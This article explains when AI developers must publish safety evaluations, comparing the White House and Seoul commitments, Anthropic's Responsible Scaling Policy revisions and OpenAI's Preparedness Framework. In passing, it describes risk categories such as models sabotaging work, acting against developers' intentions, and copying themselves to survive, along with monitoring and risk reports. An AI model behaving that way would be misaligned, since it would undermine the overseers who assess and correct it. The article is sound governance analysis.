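# When Do AI Developers' Safety Evaluations Have to Be Published?

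## How does a safety evaluation become a public document?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer networks. They also publish documents describing some of the results. The duties to test and to publish come from separate promises, which often have different conditions. A developer may have to test a model because training has made it much more capable, but have to publish an account of the results only if it releases the model.

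Most of these promises are in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies for finding and limiting severe risks from their own models. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has the Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists a timeline for testing as one element that such policies share. Testing can take place before deployment, during training or after deployment. Only some of those moments coincide with a product launch,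 which is when developers usually publish.

### From trigger to publication

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gives the clearest example of the order of events. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the details below are no longer its current rules.

The process starts with a trigger, an event that obliges the developer to test. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic first ran a preliminary assessment to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested in full. A model met that standard if its results on automated tests in risky subjects improved by the equivalent of at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or if it had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute combines the computing power spent on training with improvements in algorithms. The Responsible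 Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could also order full testing at discretion. If a model fell short of the standard, Anthropic did not have to test it further. All of this happened inside the company, often with a model that outsiders did not know about.

Full testing then had to establish how close the model was to a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers had to map how an attacker might use the model, run experiments, and try hard to draw the ability out, including from versions of the model not trained to refuse harmful requests. They also had to forecast how the results might change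 before the next round of testing. At this point the test team and any outside evaluators brought in by the developer hold the raw results. Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and the decision that followed within about a month of the trigger, but it set no publication deadline counted from that trigger.

The testers' findings go into an internal Capability Report (OpenAI calls it a Capabilities Report), which sets out the results and argues for a conclusion about the threshold. Anthropic's version also included a recommendation on deployment. Anthropic promised all staff with regular clearance a summary without highly sensitive material, and promised a nearly complete copy to a smaller group, who could look for technical problems. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), employees may ask for a summary of the results.

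The developer then makes a determination, its formal decision on whether the model has crossed the threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews the report and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its risk assessments as including "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". Test scores inform these decisions but do not settle them. OpenAI's framework provides for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and Anthropic would act as though a model had crossed the threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it.

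If a model crosses the threshold, or is presumed to have crossed it, a second internal document follows. The Safeguards Report argues that the model's protections are good enough for its capabilities. Anthropic had to give evidence that attackers with realistic resources could not reliably get dangerous help from the model, and that most thieves could not steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The same two executives ruled on this report.

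They also decided whether to deploy the model. Before going ahead, they had to send the decision, the underlying report and any feedback on it to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Anthropic also promised to notify part of the US government if a model needed more than the baseline protections. So a fair number of people may know what the tests found by the time a model launches, even if the results haven't been made public.

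"Deployment" can mean either selling access to a model or using it inside the company that built it. The second is called internal deployment, whether or not the company later releases the model to the public.

The last step is the public document, usually a system card or model card that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety testing. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, for example, reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results for both models. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its Capability and Safeguards Reports "when we deploy a model". A footnote added that if Anthropic did not deploy the model publicly, and instead continued training it or gave only limited access, it would "likely" share details of the evaluation with a US government entity. The results of the same tests could therefore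 be summarized for the public or shared with the government, depending on a commercial decision made after testing.

Some outsiders may see more than the public does. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company, in certain cases, to give an independent reviewer an almost unredacted risk report and ask the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewer then knows what Anthropic has redacted and can tell readers whether the redactions were reasonable, without revealing the redacted material.

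### Five questions for any promise to publish

A result can be left out at several points between the test and the public document. Readers can find those points in any promise by asking five questions.

1. What event creates the duty to publish? Release to the public is the usual answer, and it can be narrower than the trigger for testing. OpenAI's testing rules extend to significant agents that it uses only in-house, while its promise of disclosure is for "major deployments".
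2. By what date must the document appear? A promise may specify launch day, a number of days after some event, a regular interval, or nothing.
3. What must the document contain? A table of scores and a single sentence to the effect that a model "does not cross the threshold" are both reports of a result, but only the first gives a reader something to check.
4. What may the developer leave out? Some omissions protect the public, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen would be useful to the wrong people. Others protect trade secrets. It also matters whether the developer has to mark the places where it cut something.
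5. Who decides that the duty applies? Nearly always the developer does. Anthropic's current policy has a 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis of certain risky internal models, for example, and the 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that it has such a model.

The fifth question is the hardest for an outsider to investigate, because when a company concludes that a model falls outside the rule, there may be no document to look for. If a company instead misses a deadline after a launch, anyone can count how many days late it is.

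### The White House commitments of 2023

The promise to report on individual models is slightly older than the frameworks. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight voluntary commitments that leading developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy. In the sixth, the companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope".

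Under the commitment, a report should include the safety evaluations the company conducted, serious limits on the model's performance, a discussion of societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. In the first commitment, the companies also promised to disclose their red-teaming procedures in the same reports.

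A public release obliges the company to publish a report, but the commitment sets no deadline. The commitment's purpose arguably implies that the report is due around launch. Its stated rationale is that users should understand the known capabilities and limits of the systems they use, and a report published months after people start using a model does little to help them do so. The company also ran the adversarial tests to judge whether the model was fit to deploy, so the results ought to exist by launch day. Publication around launch seems the better reading of what the signatories meant, but it is an inference, and a company that published late could reply that it had kept to the letter of its promise.

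OpenAI's practice shows how much room that left. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, prepared for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, lists the system cards OpenAI had released since signing, including those for GPT-4o, o1 and the video generator Sora. For deep research, a product it had already introduced, OpenAI promised a card "before we expand access", which meant before more users got the product but after the first ones had it.

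Companies should report evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but a short parenthesis limits this "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Companies have no test for what is responsible and no duty to tell readers when something is missing.

It is also unclear which models the commitments cover. They apply to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, almost every flagship model since then is in scope. If the frontier moves, a company whose new model is less powerful than a rival's does not have to publish a report, however capable the model is. Words such as "significant" are similarly open to interpretation, and since the text names no one to settle these questions, each company decides for itself.

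The companies promised red-teaming for "all major public releases" of models in scope, so testing and publication had nearly the same trigger. Neither promise covered a model that was never released publicly. The triggers diverged as developers took on duties to test earlier, during training and before internal use, while the duty to publish did not shift as early.

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. A second version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), repeated that intention in September.

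### The Seoul commitments of 2024

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, again including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

This time there was a deadline, but for a different kind of document. Each company was to publish a safety framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which took place in February 2025. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the statement that closed the summit, gives the same deadline. A company could meet it by publishing a policy, before reporting any test results under that policy.

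The signatories went further on testing than in 2023. In paragraph I, they committed to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. In paragraph VII, the companies also agreed to "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above", meaning the six paragraphs on assessing and managing risk.

How much that requires depends on what "implementation" means. On a narrow reading, a company complies by describing its general process. The UK government leaned toward this reading in its press release, which mentions transparency on the companies' "approaches" to safety. On a wider reading, implementing a promise to assess models means carrying out the assessments, so the company has to report on those. The wording fits the wider reading better, but it doesn't specify a date, what a report must contain, or whether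 every model needs its own report.

The signatories affirmed a set of existing best practices, including public reporting on their models' capabilities, limitations, and "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". That item repeats the heading of the sixth White House commitment almost word for word, but it omits the text beneath the heading, which calls for a report on each significant release and lists what the report should contain. Anyone who wants to hold a company to a report for each release therefore has to rely on the 2023 White House text.

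The exceptions also changed. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. Commercial secrecy was not an explicit ground in the White House text, which also had no such balancing test. The company should still share whatever it cannot publish, in more detail, with "trusted actors", including its home government, "as appropriate", but again there is no timetable. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) is an attempt to fill in some of the detail. Its list includes which internal groups and outside bodies will carry out evaluations and how many weeks or months they will have.

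In Paragraph VIII, companies agree to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public are involved in assessing risks and checking adherence to the framework. A company that involves none of them can comply by saying so. The commitments never mention internal deployment separately. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes this omission because much of the risk may come from companies using AI in-house to develop more AI.

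The missing date limited what critics could allege a year later, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro some weeks before its model card. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, accused Google of violating "the spirit" of paragraph I by publishing late. It alleged an explicit violation only of paragraph VIII, on the grounds that Google had not stated whether governments took part in the testing.

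## What does Anthropic promise to publish, and when?

The Seoul commitments left each company to decide when it would report test results. From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) linked publication to the launch of a model. Since then, Anthropic has promised reports on a regular schedule, plus a separate analysis of any model it judges to be unusually capable or risky. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of the RSP, in force since 8 July 2026, as the current policy.

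### Publication at launch, 2024–2026

In version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024, Anthropic introduced Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports and promised to post overviews of past reports on a public page. The policy had previously required full tests after three months of improvements to a model, and Anthropic's own review that year found that it had overrun this interval by three days. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months because, according to the changelog in version 3.4, the shorter one "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" over improving their methods.

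Under version 2.2, public summaries of both reports were due "when we deploy a model". Anthropic ran its preliminary assessments on existing models as well as new ones, and it measured the six months in calendar time because it had no better way to measure the effect of fine-tuning. A model already on sale could therefore need a full retest when no launch was planned, and the summary would have had no obvious publication date.

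The word "deploy" was also ambiguous, because Anthropic's deployment safeguards applied to use by its own employees as well as by customers. Anthropic did not have to publish a summary when staff began using a model, however, because the footnote about sharing details of unreleased models with a US government body rules out that reading. The company could test a model in full and use it internally for months without having to publish anything.

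Version 2.2 contained a few smaller promises. The baseline safeguards, called ASL-2 (for AI Safety Level), included publishing model cards, so each launch required a card even if the model had not needed full testing. Other updates did not depend on a launch. Anthropic promised to "share an update on our progress" around the time a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours, and it hoped to publish updates on models' hacking abilities about every six months.

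### The redesign of February 2026

Anthropic replaced this system with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to increase "the transparency and accountability of our decision-making". The main new public reporting measure was the Risk Report, which assesses the risks from the company's models. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, whether or not it has launched anything.

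The rewrite weakened other promises. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In version 3, Anthropic separates the measures it expects to achieve on its own from a stricter list that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone. Outsiders now have fewer fixed rules to judge the company by and depend more on its account of its reasoning.

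The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected to that exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that Anthropic had broken promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

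For each model a Risk Report covers, Anthropic must report its evaluations of the model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and describe the safeguards in place. It must also assess the remaining risk, discuss whether any capability threshold has been crossed, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. Finally, it must report notable departures from the practices it described in the previous report, so if Anthropic drops a safeguard it had described, the next report should disclose the change.

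The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and send it to the board and the Trust. The board and the Trust must give their own approval only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with the risks that other companies' systems already pose.

### Which models a Risk Report covers

Each Risk Report describes Anthropic's models and activities as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic added this allowance in version 3.4 so staff would not have to add recent changes to a long document at short notice.

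The report must cover every model that is publicly deployed on the coverage date. The rule for internally deployed models is narrower. Anthropic has to include one only if, by the time of publication, it has determined that the model could pose risks that "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier Risk Report. Only two kinds of risk count for this purpose:

- **High-stakes misalignment:** a model with wide access to sensitive systems could sabotage work in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely.
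- **Automated R&D:** models could take over or greatly accelerate the work of large research teams, including those that build AI.

The one minimum Anthropic set is that any internal model it is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research is in scope. An internal model's ability to help with biological weapons does not bring it into scope, presumably because that danger comes mainly from outside users.

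These rules allow a long delay. The August 2026 report had a coverage date of 15 July and came out on 14 August, so Anthropic used the full 30 days. The next report is due by 14 February 2027. If Anthropic's staff began using a riskier model on 16 July, the public might first read about it in a Risk Report seven months later.

### Off-cycle updates and the 30-day clock

To shorten that delay, Anthropic promises to publish analyses of individual models between Risk Reports. If it publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, the analysis is due at deployment. If it determines that an internally deployed model could pose misalignment or automated R&D risks significantly greater than those it has already analysed, the analysis is due "within 30 days of determining" this.

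The 30 days therefore start when Anthropic determines internally that a model poses significantly greater risks, however long the model has been in use. If staff begin using a model on 1 March and Anthropic makes this determination on 1 May, the analysis is due on 31 May, three months after first use. If Anthropic never makes the determination, the analysis never becomes due. Version 3.4 sets no date by which the company must decide, and does not require it to announce that it has considered the question. The analysis does not have to include the date of the determination, which readers would need to check whether Anthropic met the 30-day deadline.

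Some features of the system make a long delay less likely. The August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on a review process before internal deployment, which gives Anthropic an early chance to consider the question. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. Each Risk Report must also discuss whether decisions to deploy in-scope models internally since the last report still appear reasonable. But a model is in scope only if Anthropic has determined that its risks are significantly greater, so this discussion would not cover a model that the company had wrongly judged unremarkable.

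"Significantly" greater is open to interpretation, as the case of an unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2 shows. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic described Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", another of its models. On a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. On a combined index of capabilities, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. The first result looks like a significant increase in the risk from automated research and the second does not, and the policy lets Anthropic decide which matters more.

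Risk Reports and off-cycle updates also have different baselines. For a Risk Report, Anthropic compares an internal model with those in earlier Risk Reports, but for an off-cycle update, it compares the model with every model it has analysed in public, including in system cards. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which was much more capable than the models in the February Risk Report. An internal model about as capable as Mythos Preview might then have belonged in the August Risk Report without ever requiring an off-cycle update.

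Anthropic has revised the off-cycle rules at least once since version 3.0. Its changelog lists no changes to them for *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), apart from minor edits for style and clarity across the policy. According to the changelog, version 3.3, in force from 26 May 2026, "refines our approach to off-cycle updates regarding the risks of individual models". The wording of 3.0 and 3.1 therefore predates this revision. None of the five changes listed for version 3.4 concerns these rules, so the wording of 3.3 carried over. The revision concerns the events that oblige Anthropic to publish, but the entry for 3.3 doesn't specify whether it widened or narrowed the duty. Readers have to work that out from the redline, a marked-up comparison that Anthropic posts with each revision.

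| Event | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic launches a model | Model card, and summaries of any Capability and Safeguards Reports | Analysis of the model, if Anthropic determines that it is significantly more capable than those already analysed |
| Anthropic uses a riskier model only in-house | No public document; details "likely" go to a US government body | Analysis within 30 days of Anthropic's determination |
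| Time passes without a launch | Updates on hacking abilities about every six months, as a hope | Risk Report every three to six months |

Version 3.4 is weaker than version 2.2 in one respect. It describes system cards as documents Anthropic produces, but Anthropic no longer promises one for each launch. If Anthropic releases a model it considers only modestly better than the last, the policy requires no new document until the next Risk Report. Anthropic has continued to publish system cards, and it covers its legal duties in separate documents.

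### What Anthropic can leave out

Anthropic's stated reasons for redacting the public version of a Risk Report include legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Since version 3.4, it must disclose the existence of every redaction, which the February report had already done. It also aims to briefly justify each one, though it warns that many of these justifications will be "very high-level".

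Marked redactions improve on the White House and Seoul commitments, which let a company leave something out without telling anyone. However, the intellectual property ground for redaction is very wide. It covers technical details of models, training methods and "other confidential business information", and much of the evidence about a model's risks could fit that description.

Anthropic used a narrower test for redactions when it tried out the format in 2025. According to Anthropic (2025), it withheld commercially sensitive text only where the public benefit did not justify revealing it, which resembles the balancing test in the Seoul commitments. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to "aim to minimize redactions" and makes the balancing test one of the questions for an external reviewer, so nobody outside the company applies it when a report has no such reviewer.

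Employees who have read the unredacted report provide another check, because they can object if the public version misleads. In version 3.4, Anthropic reduced the group promised that report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. The rest get a minimally redacted copy. Anthropic said it made the change because some of the material is sensitive and the company is still growing.

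### What Anthropic has published

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its stronger ASL-3 protections for the model and published a report about them. That report is the main public document on safeguards under the old design. In version 3.4, Anthropic describes the protections as including classifiers that block dangerous requests, controls on who can get exemptions, continual testing for ways around the safeguards, and tighter security.

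Anthropic published the first document resembling a Risk Report on 28 October 2025, together with an internal review and a review by METR. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* "as practice for potential future Responsible Scaling Policy obligations". They assessed the risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act against their developers' intentions, and found it very low but not fully negligible. They focused on evidence up to 20 August, 69 days before publication, which is more than twice the gap that version 3.4 now permits.

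Anthropic published the next one, the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, on 10 February 2026. METR later recorded five redacted passages in it. Version 2.2 required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 could not, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had therefore promised a sabotage report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. This was sensible because the duty to publish no longer depended on whether Anthropic thought a model had crossed an uncertain threshold.

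The first periodic *Risk Report* (2026) appeared later that month. It is at least 102 pages long, with one appendix entirely redacted by Anthropic. Opus 4.6 was the most capable model in the report's analysis of automated R&D. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion in that analysis.

Between the two Risk Reports, Anthropic published a single-model analysis, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April. Three days later it issued a corrected version. One correction clarified that Anthropic had tested only a key component of its monitoring system against deliberate attack. Another limited some statements about risk to failures similar to those Anthropic had found in Mythos Preview. Anthropic listed both changes at the front of the document.

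The August 2026 Risk Report is the longest of these documents, at 186 pages. It covers Mythos 5 and other models, including two unreleased ones. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to use it widely even in-house. Model 2, the stronger of the two, was for internal use only. The report also includes a review of the misalignment assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration in AI progress of less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures there. Anthropic also redacted parts of a broader METR assessment of that acceleration, published on 5 November, which prevented METR from sharing forecasts of how future models would perform.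 Anthropic said it made these redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated 9 November 2026. Zinner reports that Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold for automated R&D, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic planned to publish more soon on whether AI progress was accelerating. The card gave readers reason to think the threshold was close, and Anthropic made a determination about it within a day.

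### When external review is compulsory

Anthropic has to obtain an external review only when a Risk Report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated R&D. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each make that judgment.

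The Trust can also request a public or private review at any time, a power it gained in version 3.2 (April 2026). It did not request a review of the August report. Mowshowitz thought that, at a minimum, it should request one next time.

Anthropic can reach the threshold in two ways. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is that AI progress reaches double its normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means that two normal years of progress happen in one. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined yearly gain is 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, it is 9 × 9 = 81.

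Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of a runaway process, so in version 3.4 it clarified that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. But each revision also affects when Anthropic must bring in a reviewer. Mowshowitz writes that he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally, and he expects developers to modify a threshold when a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

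On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based the determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The safety policy did not require Anthropic to tell anyone outside the company until its next Risk Report, which could come as late as February. Each Risk Report has to discuss the thresholds, but the off-cycle updates required between reports cover models in use, not forecasts.

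It is unclear whether the determination makes an external review compulsory, but the better reading is that Anthropic's next report needs one. Read literally, the rule could apply "highly capable" only to a model, and Anthropic does not think Mythos 5.2 has met the threshold. The company would then have reached the threshold without having a highly capable model, and could redact its next report heavily without a reviewer. That reading makes little sense of the rule, because a doubling in the rate of progress occurs across a series of models and no single model could cause it. Anthropic's plans for this threshold also include Risk Reports on its new security and oversight measures, "subject to external review" by at least one disinterested party, with no condition about redactions. In the prospectus, Anthropic said only that it was still "evaluating the implications".

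Anthropic's reviews so far have been voluntary, on terms that differ from those of compulsory review. When review is compulsory, Anthropic must send the report to a reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and the reviewer may publish anything that is not confidential. METR published its two reviews of the August report 67 and 83 days after the report came out. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, though it made no redactions. The second, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), said that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July.

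### Periodic or release-linked reporting?

Periodic reports can cover models that a company never releases. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions of models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Under version 2.2, Anthropic would not have had to tell the public about Model 2. The August report covered it, which led to headlines such as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

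The schedule also continues when launches stop. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but the February deadline still applies. If publication still depended on launches, the pause would have cut off most reporting on new models just as the company was becoming more worried about them.

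Some problems aren't tied to a particular launch, so they don't fit well in a system card. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Periodic reporting can be slow to reveal such problems. The failure was still going on when Anthropic published its February report, and the public learned of it four months after it ended. Off-cycle updates would not have helped, because they concern new models, and Anthropic generally reports departures from its described safeguards in the next Risk Report.

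Regular reports let readers compare answers to the same question over time. For example, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "very low" in February and "low" in August. If it published a separate report for each launch instead, readers would have to work out whether the company's overall view had changed or the new model was different.

The main argument for reporting at launch is that customers and critics need an account of a model when people start using it. Even with the 30-day allowance, a Risk Report is out of date when it appears, and Mowshowitz remarked that a one-month lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while. A launch is also public, so anyone can check whether the document came out the same day, which they can't do for a deadline that starts with a private determination.

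Anthropic wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay applicable for several months, while system cards cover individual releases. This division makes sense, and Anthropic has followed it in 2026. Its weakness is that the current policy firmly promises only the periodic Risk Reports.

Mowshowitz was sceptical of periodic reports at first but changed his mind after reading the August one. He found that Anthropic had revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose, though he was assuming that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it". GovAI also valued the reports for their transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. System cards have the same problem, and better timing cannot solve it.

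Changing when the 30-day clock starts could solve the problem of late determinations. Starting it on the first day of internal use would give outsiders less reason to worry about them, but Anthropic would then owe a report on every exploratory model, most of which probably pose no new risk. A more workable rule would start the clock when Anthropic begins to use a model for large-scale, fully autonomous research, the one concrete criterion it already applies to the scope of Risk Reports.

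The legal requirements Anthropic has advocated are narrower than its current practice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the company has long advocated risk assessment requirements for "commercially released models", which would leave out a system like Model 2. After a series of cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process for voluntarily publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour beyond its system cards, with "clear criteria for what we report and when we report it". Those criteria would be easier to enforce than the 30-day rule if they depended on events that outsiders can date.

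## What does OpenAI promise to publish, and when?

Anthropic now reports on a regular schedule, while OpenAI's promise to publish still depends on deployment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires it to test a fairly wide range of models, including some that only its own staff use. OpenAI promises to publish results "for major deployments", but the framework does not define "major".

OpenAI has published two versions of the Preparedness Framework, and it was still using the second, dated 15 April 2025, in the autumn of 2026. In May 2026, it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws. OpenAI (2026) wrote at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's September post about a new model, still linked to the April 2025 announcement of version 2.

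### The Scorecard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) used a Scorecard, a table that rated catastrophic risk in four main categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself and survive with little human help. The Scorecard template also had a row for "unknown unknowns".

OpenAI would give each model two ratings in each category, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. The pre-mitigation rating described the model without safeguards, in the most dangerous form OpenAI knew how to produce, including versions fine-tuned for misuse. The post-mitigation rating would come from running the same tests with the model's safeguards in place. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation rating was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that rating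 was high or lower. The company planned to test before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled.

In the beta, OpenAI promised to "maintain" a frequently updated Scorecard, but not to publish it. The Preparedness team, which ran the tests, was to report monthly to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), OpenAI's leadership and the board. Other staff could see reports and decisions, with redactions. The beta ends with two worked examples in which a worrying result passes through each of these bodies, and neither includes a step where OpenAI tells the public. OpenAI listed system cards among its existing safety measures but did not require them to include the Scorecard. Its promise to report results publicly came from the White House commitments, which the beta cites.

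In practice, OpenAI published its ratings in system cards. The card for GPT-4o rated the model medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories. OpenAI could deploy only models rated medium or lower, so readers could check the published ratings against that rule. However, a system card recorded the ratings at launch, while the Scorecard described in the beta would also be updated during training, and OpenAI never promised to publish those updates.

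### The rewrite of April 2025

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced version 2 of the framework and described the Capabilities Report as the new name for the Scorecard. The Capabilities Report is narrower, however, because the Scorecard rated both a model's danger and the effect of its safeguards, whereas version 2 covers safeguards in a separate Safeguards Report. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the pair of reports "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP".

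OpenAI gave four reasons for the rewrite. Stronger models would need safeguards that took more planning, more companies were building frontier models, and OpenAI had learned from a year of using such policies. It was also releasing improved models more often, because advances in reasoning could add abilities without a major training run. OpenAI therefore wanted automated tests that could keep up. The faster pace also makes a rule that ties publication to major deployments less useful, since more of the company's progress comes in smaller updates.

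Several of the changes affect what the public learns:

- OpenAI dropped the low and medium ratings because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. Two thresholds remain. A model at High could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and a model at Critical could open up new ones. Readers can no longer see a model move from low to medium, which used to give some early warning.
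- OpenAI stopped rating models after mitigation. It called rerunning capability tests on a model with safeguards a "flawed approach" and said that it would assess each safeguard more thoroughly instead. This is a reasonable change, because a model that refuses a test question may still answer a cleverly reworded one. But the reader now has to follow an argument about safeguards, where before there was a rating to compare with a rule.
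- OpenAI now has three Tracked Categories, the areas it must measure: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It removed persuasion from the framework, saying that many of the problems need solutions across society, and now handles it through other policies. Nuclear and radiological threats became a Research Category, partly because much of the relevant information is classified. For Research Categories, OpenAI promises to share summaries of its findings only "where feasible".

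Version 2 also weakened a promise about outside checks. Under the beta, qualified third parties were to audit the Scorecard evaluations to check that OpenAI reported the results accurately. Under version 2, OpenAI brings in outside evaluators if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". OpenAI didn't include this change in its list of the main changes.

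In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, called version 2 "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". He thought OpenAI was reasoning more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together, and he welcomed its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But he found the proposed safeguards against misalignment worrying, and noted that cybersecurity was the only category with a threshold that triggered them.

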